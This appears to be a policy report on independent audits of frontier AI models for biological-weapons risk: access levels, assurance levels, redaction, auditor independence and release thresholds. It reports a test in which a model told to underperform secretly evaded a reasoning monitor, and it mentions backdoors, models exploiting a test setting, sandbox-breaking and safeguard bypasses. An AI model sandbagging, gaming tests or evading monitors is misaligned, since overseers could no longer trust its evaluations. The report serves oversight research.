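With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers. This can also include access to earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning, and the option to switch filters off. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal values and may also be able to retrain it on new data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change all of the internal values and retrain the model in any way.

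Evaluators who can see a model's internal probabilities can detect dangerous knowledge that they might miss by reading its answers alone. A language model chooses each word by assigning probabilities to the possible next words. Suppose it gives the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 2% of the time. An evaluator with black-box access who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), and may conclude that the model doesn't know it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 2% from a single query. An attacker who can't see them could still find the answer by asking hundreds of times, if they had some way to recognise it.

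Access to a helpful-only version can matter even more. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with refusals counted as right. OpenAI's threshold for concern on that test is 80%, so whether the model exceeds it depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI cautiously treated the model as above the threshold. Testing a helpful-only version would have given a single score instead of a range.

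An evaluator might need information about the training data, how the developer set up the product, the results of internal tests and the design of the safeguards. For example, an evaluator who can read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was following those instructions. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire about key claims.

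Detailed records can reveal faults in a test that don't show up in its scores. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick out the working proteins from a group of five without being told how many worked. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some development versions had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one did. An outsider who saw only the scores would have had little reason to suspect this. OpenAI has since retired the test.

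Time limits what evaluators can do with the access they have. In one to three weeks, they can run tests they already have and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute did not complete its agentic tests of how well people could monitor Astra, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. But a longer assessment can delay a launch, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

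More of one kind of access can partly compensate for less of another. For example, an evaluator with little time needs fewer repeated queries if they can see word probabilities. But even extensive black-box querying is unlikely to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only in response to a particular trigger.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels and describe the benefits of each. The final column of the table follows mostly from what the next level adds.

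| Level | What the evaluator gets | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including a helpful-only version and raw reasoning; basic information, with more on safeguards; at least 20 business days | Missing an ability that ordinary prompting brings out; mistaking a refusal for ignorance; overlooking obvious gaps in safeguards | Missing an ability that appears only after retraining; overlooking hidden behaviour or flaws in the developer's own tests |
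| AL2 | AL1 plus retraining on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed account of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | Missing rare answers or abilities that prompts do not bring out; overlooking weak points in particular filters or poor test methods | Missing behaviour that only the model's internal workings reveal |
| AL3 | AL2 plus white-box access, details of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Missing many hidden abilities; mistaking deliberate underperformance for inability; accepting misreported internal results | Missing anything in models or records that the developer does not disclose |

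They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 when a release depends on the audit's result. They also match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The 20-day figure comes from that code.

Their account of AL1 is inconsistent about time. They say evaluators at this level have too little time to repeat tests or design their own, but they give AL1 the same 20-day minimum as AL2 and elsewhere describe 20 days as long enough for both.

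On this scale, the GPT-5.5 assessment fell below AL1 because SecureBio had no helpful-only version and less than a third of the recommended time. For the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment, SecureBio had a helpful-only version but only 18 days, including weekends. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

Black-box access may also become less useful as models improve. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging can look for signs in its written reasoning, but OpenAI has warned that Astra could sandbag undetected. In one of the tests behind that warning, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not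 evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. The result does mean that the raw reasoning AL1 provides is no longer a reliable check for sandbagging.

The internal values available at AL3 might provide a better one. The evidence comes from open-weight models, because no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, since its main elements have precedents and the remaining security risks seem manageable.

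### From access to assurance

An evaluator could have complete access to one model and still know little about the company that made it. The company might have tested a different version from the one it sells, or ignored its own release rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that cover the whole company. The AALs are easy to confuse with the access levels, which have similar names.

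| Level | Length and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests find; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable tests; a mismatch between the tested and released models | Problems outside the areas sampled; long-running concealment |
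| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspection of hardware, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

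Suppose a company claims that its filters block dangerous biology requests. At AAL-1, an auditor would send such requests to the version the company supplied and report whether anything obvious got through. At AAL-2, the auditor would also read incident records, interview staff, rerun some of the company's tests and check that customers were using the same model. At AAL-3, the auditor would probably notice if the company later loosened the filters. At AAL-4, the auditor should detect even a secret copy of the model running without the filters.

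SecureBio's published assessments resemble the technical half of an AAL-1 audit because they cover a company's models but not its decisions. Brundage and colleagues' scale does not exactly match Charnock and colleagues' scale, because AAL-1 includes some of the internal values that Charnock and colleagues classify as grey-box access.

Audits that provide more confidence cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million a year. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026, given enough investment, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take until 2027 at the earliest.

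The weaknesses found so far in biological testing are mostly mismatched versions, unusual test formats and incomplete summaries, and none of them implies fraud. An AAL-2 audit would catch many of these, so moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most useful next step. The case for the higher levels depends on how likely a developer is to cheat, as Volkswagen did.

### Protecting the model

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and deeper access might let an outsider reconstruct some of its parameters. An evaluator who learns where a filter fails could leak that knowledge to an attacker. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry methods from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack.

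Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can control most of these risks. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the developer's servers, using accounts that expire automatically. The developer can screen each person before they start, show them only what their role requires, and record what they do. Evaluators would read the most sensitive documents on site, under supervision. Other industries already use similar controls. In company takeovers, for instance, a "clean team" may examine a rival's secrets if its members take no part in decisions that those secrets could influence.

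Evaluators also need protection from developers, because a developer that can watch a test could train its next model to pass it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that the developer can neither observe nor influence. Hiding the test from the developer conflicts with logging everything an evaluator does, because a full log would contain the test questions. A neutral party could hold the log and open it only if someone suspected misuse.

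In principle, secure hardware could also protect both sides by running a test without showing the developer the questions or the evaluator the model's parameters. The privacy organisation OpenMined has tried its software for this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

The strength of the security objection depends on the type of access. It is strongest against white-box access, because a company cannot recall stolen parameters, and a confidentiality agreement only lets it punish the thief afterwards. It is weaker when a few vetted biologists query a helpful-only model through a controlled interface. Some of the developer's own staff already have that access, so extending it to a few outsiders adds little risk. This access also produced the most new information in the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment.

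Staff time is another obstacle, since someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each assessment, and adopting standard terms so that the two sides do not have to negotiate everything from scratch.

### Hazardous findings and who may redact them

A thorough report on a model's biological abilities could help an attacker, for example by listing the dangerous questions that the model answers best. In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio therefore replaced the hazardous parts of the model's replies with bracketed labels. A reader can see that the model refused a harmful request and then named a suitable tool, without learning what the request or the tool was.

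Brundage and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the audit report. The public would get a summary or redacted version. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. At AAL-3, a body that oversees auditors would also get the full text. The company could correct factual errors but should have no undue influence over the conclusions.

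Under its published principles, SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication. The developer may identify confidential business information for removal, but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio withholds hazardous information, which it identifies by checking BioTIER's list of subjects to refuse, by consulting people from universities, civil society and government, or both. It also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

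SecureBio publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's summary. The public learned of GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% refusal rate from one of these reports.

Other evaluators have accepted tighter terms. METR evaluated the same model under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, and there is no sign that OpenAI removed anything unfavourable. But a company with a right of approval can block a finding, which it cannot do if it may only identify trade secrets. David Relman's agreement was stricter, since he could not name the company that had hired him and whose chatbot had alarmed him.

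Under SecureBio's rules, the public still cannot check whether a passage withheld as hazardous really was hazardous. An evaluator might be too cautious, or might give in to a client that called an embarrassing finding dangerous. A government office or oversight body with the full report could compare it with the published version and say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

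## Who should run the audits

An auditor of biological risk needs specialists in fields such as virology to write questions and judge answers, and engineers who can bring out a model's full ability. These people handle hazardous information, so they need secure systems and careful vetting. The auditor needs enough of them to start at short notice, since a developer may allow only a week or two for the audit. They must also be able to report unfavourable results without losing their income. Some audits also require security clearance, because governments keep secret much of what they know about past weapons programmes and about groups that want such weapons now. An auditor without that knowledge may test the wrong stage of an attack.

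No existing body has all of this.

### Non-profit specialists

SecureBio comes closest to filling this role for biology. According to *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organisation's previous year (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), its tests appear in the safety reports or risk frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It works with developers before they release models, usually on a short timetable, and publishes its own reports. Its AI team tripled during 2025.

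Mueller and Donoughe list four sources of funding for SecureBio: a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, grants from the developers' own association (the Frontier Model Forum), licence fees from developers that use its tests, and a contract with the US government's testing centre. SecureBio also belongs to a consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI, that will build and adapt biological tests for the European Commission over three years. This range of funders makes SecureBio less dependent on any one client. It also means that developers and regulators increasingly rely on the same few tests, so a gap in those tests could mislead all of them.

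A less obvious conflict of interest comes from SecureBio's work on safeguards. In 2025 it gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data, and developers used them for several leading models. When SecureBio later tests one of these models, it is partly evaluating its own work. The safeguards work is valuable, but readers of the test report ought to know about it.

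RAND has biologists, AI engineers and policy analysts in one centre, and its long history of defence research gives it experience with classified material. RAND's Steph Guerra came from NIST, where she built up the federal government's capacity to test models for national security risks. RAND's biological work includes a 2024 trial of attack planning, tests of open-weight models and a reanalysis, with SecureBio, of the novice laboratory trial. Most of its published work compares models or methods, and it has a much smaller public record of testing a single unreleased model to a deadline.

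### Contractors and national laboratories

Deloitte, better known for accountancy, gained much of its expertise in this field by buying the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2024. It graded the plans in Anthropic's trial of weapons acquisition. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science, a scientific contractor to US government agencies, helped develop virology tasks for Anthropic.

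Such firms can put staff on a project quickly, and some already have clearance. But the developer sets the terms and reports the results, as Anthropic did for the trial that Deloitte graded. A large consultancy may also hope to sell the developer other services, so it has more to lose than the fee for one test.

The US national laboratories have classified knowledge that most outsiders lack, along with secure buildings and working biology laboratories. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how well a model could help experts and novices with laboratory tasks. Little of what the laboratories have learned about AI models since then is public. The national laboratories are the best candidates for checking whether a test reflects real threats, but their audits would do little to reassure the public, which would have to trust findings it could not check.

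### The two government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When ministers gave it that name in February 2025, they said it would focus on risks with security implications, giving chemical and biological weapons as the first example. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AISI has no power to demand access to a model and tests under voluntary agreements.

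AISI has published some biological findings, though mostly without naming the models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and now nearly a year old, found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task as those with only the internet. It also found that AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

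The American counterpart is CAISI, which sits within NIST at the Commerce Department. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it models with few or no safeguards. Specialists from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

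In principle that is excellent access, but the public has seen little of what it produced. The announcement contained no biological results. In late 2024 the centre, then under an earlier name, published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it had run jointly with its British counterpart. Both sets of tests covered biology. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

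AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI according to Transformer, and about eight times as much according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would double that. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year, though he withdrew an amendment for that amount. In October, the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

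### For and against government testers

A government tester can design tests around secret intelligence and check findings too hazardous to publish, which a private body could not easily do. It also needs no fee from the developer, so a damaging result would not reduce its income.

The main objection is political control. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials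 could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

A government can also ignore its own testers, and accurate findings are of little use if nobody has to act on them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to it. But the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, and Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on it.

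AISI has more influence at home, and Transformer noted that developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Its weakness is that the models belong to companies in another country. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing.

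IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* points out that AISI had recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by an earlier Mythos model. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and AISI's director said the company's explanation was that only US organisations could use the model. But when access is voluntary, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is withholding it as punishment or as a matter of policy. Even if Anthropic was not retaliating, other testers might conclude that publishing unfavourable findings puts their access at risk.

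The AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that by October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

Unlike government testers, private testers can work for several governments, publish results that ministers would rather withhold, and keep working after a change of president. But they usually lack classified knowledge, and they depend on companies for access and often for money. It would make sense for private specialists to run and publish most of the tests, while cleared officials tell them which abilities matter and read the unredacted results. This arrangement fails if the officials can stop publication, so the specialists would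 need a right, agreed in advance, to publish everything that is not hazardous.

### Britain's new biosecurity lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026, will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Although the lab's name suggests it could run biological audits, the announcement does not mention testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. The lab is part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

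The lab would also have a conflict of interest as an auditor. The government is contributing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models, along with access and technical support. Two-thirds of the headline figure therefore comes from companies the lab would have to audit. Because credits can't be spent on salaries, the lab would depend on them less than on cash, but if it built its research around a company's model, it would suffer if the company withdrew that model. That risk is tolerable for vaccine research. If ministers want the lab to audit the same models, they would need to pay for its computing or give the auditing to a separate body.

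### When the auditor has bad news

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen as a warning in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The accountancy firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its books, and it ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research that found a systematic bias in financial auditing towards conclusions that managers like, even without outright fraud.

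The bias can affect even an honest auditor. Suppose a firm earns $500,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a damaging report would make losing the contract 30 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of publishing it is $600,000. If the firm softened the report and was found out, it might lose its entire business, worth perhaps $10 million. But if the chance of being found out is only 5%, the expected cost of softening the report is $500,000, so the firm does slightly better by softening it.

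Reformers can change that calculation by having someone other than the developer award the next contract, so that an auditor risks less income by reporting honestly. They can also have an outsider read the full report and evidence, which makes softened findings more likely to be exposed. At a 20% chance of exposure, softening would have an expected cost of $2 million.

The answers to four questions show how exposed each kind of auditor is.

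| Auditor | Who picks it? | Who pays? | Who controls the report? | What could bad news cost it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | The developer | Sometimes the developer; also grants and licence fees | SecureBio, for its own report | Future access, fees and licences |
| METR | The developer, by agreeing to give access | Donors; companies supply free use of models | METR, though OpenAI had to approve its GPT-5.6 post | Future access |
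| Commercial contractor | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer | The next contract, and other business |
| Government institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | The government | Future access, or political support |
| Auditor paid by a pooled fund | The fund | All contributing developers | Depends on the fund's rules | Little, unless developers leave the fund |

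An auditor can depend on a developer for access even when it doesn't depend on it for money. METR runs on donations, so no developer can cut its fee. It still gave OpenAI the right to approve its post, because a tester needs access that only the developer can grant.

The main attempt to set rules for this is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are themselves evaluators. It has five requirements, which SecureBio sets out along with its own way of meeting each:

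- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for versions close to the one on sale and for versions without safeguards. If it did not get enough access to judge something important, its public report says so.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and discloses which. Payment never depends on the result, and no developer may control its work.
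- **Control of the analysis.** It chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report.
- **Transparent methods and results.** It discloses which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, on which versions and over what period.
- **Sensitive information.** It applies the redaction rules that the previous section describes.

SecureBio tries to stop developers from preparing for its tests. It keeps holdout sets, gives developers only summary scores, and forbids them to train on its material. It also places distinctive strings of text in its tests to detect leaks.

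These rules would have let David Relman name the company whose chatbot had alarmed him and publish his general conclusion. They have also held up in a mild test. SecureBio published GPT-5.6 Sol's weak refusal rate, and OpenAI later gave SecureBio access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But none of these findings stopped a launch, so nobody knows how a developer would treat an auditor whose report cost it months of sales.

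The AEF-1 standard protects the current report better than the evaluator's chances of future work, because a company can still decline to rehire an evaluator that followed every rule. The standard was also written by evaluators, and SecureBio checks its own compliance with it. This self-policing is a reasonable start for a young profession, but it is not outside supervision.

### A pooled fund and licensed auditors

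Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025, that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year at leading companies, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, even $10 million would buy at least 16 audits at the lowest level of assurance.

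An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period, as auditors of UK-listed companies already do. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

An auditor could report bad news much more safely under this scheme, because the developer would no longer decide whether the auditor got more work. The developer could still refuse to hand over its next model, or leave the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, which would make the scheme depend at the start on the companies whose influence it is meant to limit. Unless a law requires companies to contribute and to grant access, a fund does less to make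 auditors independent of the industry as a whole than of any single developer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting the government in charge instead. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign each audit neutrally. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their own expertise, so private auditors should do the testing under public oversight. But a White House that can redirect CAISI could presumably put pressure on a clearinghouse too. The fees would also be opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out.

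Either scheme could give work to licensed private verifiers, firms that a public body has approved to audit AI models. (The section on what laws and agreements now require covers state schemes for registering or licensing them.) A licence would help most by showing clients which firms can do the work. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article about AI assurance in general, that clients cannot tell this from the outside. They rely on reputation and call one of a handful of familiar firms.

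Licensing also gives auditors a reason not to soften their reports to please clients, because a regulator could withdraw the licence of a firm that did so. The regulator would first have to discover the softening, so licensing works best if the regulator also sees the full reports.

If a model passes an audit and someone then uses it in an attack, it is unclear whether the auditor would be liable. Fathom reports that this uncertainty already discourages firms from entering the field. The problem is extreme in biology because the damage from a pandemic would exceed any auditor's assets. A licensing law could limit liability for careful auditors but not for negligent ones.

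### Too few people

More funding will lead to more audits only if there are people able to carry them out. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join the government for limited tours of duty. GovAI's trial organiser found the same shortage of experts for laboratory trials.

The shortage makes it harder to enforce strict rules on conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie warn about assessors who hold shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later. But people often move between AI companies and the organisations that might assess them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Matt Clifford, once the British prime minister's adviser on AI, now leads international affairs at Anthropic, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for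 biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). Kevin Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such a history would rule out many of the best people.

A narrower rule would do less damage if it only barred assessors from owning shares in the company they audit or taking a job there soon afterwards, and required them to disclose past work. Rules on rotating auditors need similar care. If only two or three organisations can properly test a model's biological capabilities, changing auditors every few years would soon send developers back to the first one or to a less competent one.

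Training new auditors will take time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has published a guide for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. The guide covers only existing automated tests and leaves out safeguard testing, agentic tests, expert assessment and trials with human subjects. A new firm that followed it could run a knowledge benchmark competently and still be unable to do most of a biological audit.

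Much of an audit, however, does not need a biologist. Ordinary auditors and software engineers could check most of a company's factual claims about its model versions, filters and records, which would give biologists more time to write tests, probe models and judge hazardous answers. Dividing the work this way would probably increase the number of useful audits sooner than any scheme to train more virologists.

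## From audit findings to a release decision

An auditor can establish what a model does, but someone else has to decide whether that is dangerous enough to delay, restrict or stop the release. So far, the developer has nearly always made that decision, under rules it wrote itself.

### What triggers an audit

Developers have mostly arranged outside tests in the last weeks before launching a flagship model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the US government earlier access to any model that "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes a different trigger, under which the federal government would require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses.

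Both triggers have gaps. Anthropic would judge for itself whether a model was a big enough advance. SecureBio's rule would miss a developer that sells nothing to the government, such as an academic group that publishes an open-weight model.

An audit just before launch also comes too late for the most dangerous abilities, because thieves could steal the model or employees could misuse it months earlier. Developers could instead be required to bring in an auditor whenever a checkpoint beats its predecessor by a set margin on a routine test, or before most of their staff start using a new model.

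### The biological thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy each set two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In both, the lower threshold concerns known weapons and the higher one mainly concerns new ones.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in creating a known threat | Tighten security, and add strong safeguards against misuse before release |
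| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat from start to finish without human intervention | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Give significant help to people with a basic technical background in making known weapons | Filter out weapons-related requests, and protect the model against theft |
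| Anthropic, CB-2 | Give significant help in making novel weapons that could do far more damage | Add stronger protection, since the likely users are experts |

These thresholds are all qualitative. If an auditor reports that a model scored 58% on a virology test, somebody still has to judge whether that amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice.

OpenAI's High threshold also uses an unusual baseline, the tools available in 2021. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a task with 2021 tools, 20% can with today's free tools, and 25% can with a new model. A trial with a present-day control group would find an uplift of five percentage points, but the uplift that counts towards OpenAI's threshold is fifteen. An auditor who didn't know this could report a reassuring result for a model that would count as dangerous under OpenAI's own rules.

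The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records a revision to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The same month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A developer has good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but it could also raise one that a new model is about to cross. Auditors therefore have to state which version of the threshold they used.

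### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI draws on feedback from independent experts, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate", but none of them has a vote.

Anthropic also makes its own release decisions. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, after METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the firm Frontier Design tested the model underlying both, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

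The best public example of a developer applying its highest threshold comes from cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in that field. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was at that level, the first OpenAI model to be placed there in any field. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI then judged the safeguards good enough for release.

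OpenAI took the finding seriously enough to accept delays. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, decided that the model had crossed it, specified the safeguards and judged them adequate. If a model reached Critical in biology, the framework would not require an outsider to agree at any of those steps.

A developer can also withdraw a promise to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's current policy abandons its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. An auditor's warning has much less force if the developer has not committed to act on it.

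### Decisions without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with safeguards designed for models that could help novices make biological weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

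In both cases the company added safeguards because it could not show that the model was safe without them. A rough calculation shows why that can be sensible. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.4% (20 ÷ 5,000). No biological test can reliably distinguish a 0.4% chance from zero, so a developer in that position should add the safeguards without waiting for better evidence.

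By the same reasoning, a more expensive response requires a higher chance of danger to justify it. If crossing the higher threshold meant halting development at a cost of $2 billion, that chance would have to exceed 40%. A developer therefore has reason to demand stronger evidence before it accepts that a model has crossed a higher threshold, but it also has more money to lose by accepting it. OpenAI's early warning about Astra shows that a developer will sometimes be cautious even then.

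In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgement is no longer very controversial for a leading model. The CB-2 judgement matters more and is harder to check, because CB-2 concerns experts and new weapons, while the largest laboratory trial used novices and a known virus. Outside auditors could contribute most at CB-2, but their tests are least suitable for that threshold.

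### Five ways to connect findings to release

An audit finding can influence a release through private advice, publication, a duty to comply or explain, conditions on the release, or a veto.

Most outside findings now reach the developer as **private advice**. Advice prevents harm when the developer is willing to fix a problem once it knows about it, as happened with SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. But a developer can also disagree with the advice and ignore it without anyone outside knowing. A needlessly alarming recommendation does little damage because the developer can decline it, but if the developer declines a good one, the public bears the risk.

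**Publication** makes a finding harder to suppress and lets others act on it, such as a government agency or a DNA supplier that wants to tighten its checks. But a developer can launch before the report is ready, or limit the auditors' access so that they have little to report. It can also ignore the report. OpenAI made no visible response when SecureBio published GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% refusal rate. An attacker might use the report to choose a model. Researchers who find software flaws usually give the maker a fixed period to repair them before publishing, and auditors could do the same. Publishing a false alarm damages the developer's reputation, while publishing a false reassurance again leaves the public at risk.

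Under a **duty to comply or explain**, the developer would either follow the auditor's recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so. Britain has long applied this principle to the governance of listed companies. It suits a field in which experts disagree, because a developer with a good reason can still go ahead. OpenAI, for instance, would have had to say whether it planned to raise the 66% and, if not, why. A developer could evade the duty by giving a vague explanation or claiming that the real one is too hazardous to publish, so a government office would need to read the full version. The duty could also require a named executive to sign that version and be accountable for a bad decision, though the public would still suffer the consequences.

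**Release with conditions** is the approach developers now use most. Fable 5.2, for example, still diverts most biology research tasks to an older model, but organisations that need the full abilities can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through a life sciences verification programme. These conditions make misuse harder for most people while keeping the model available to approved scientists.

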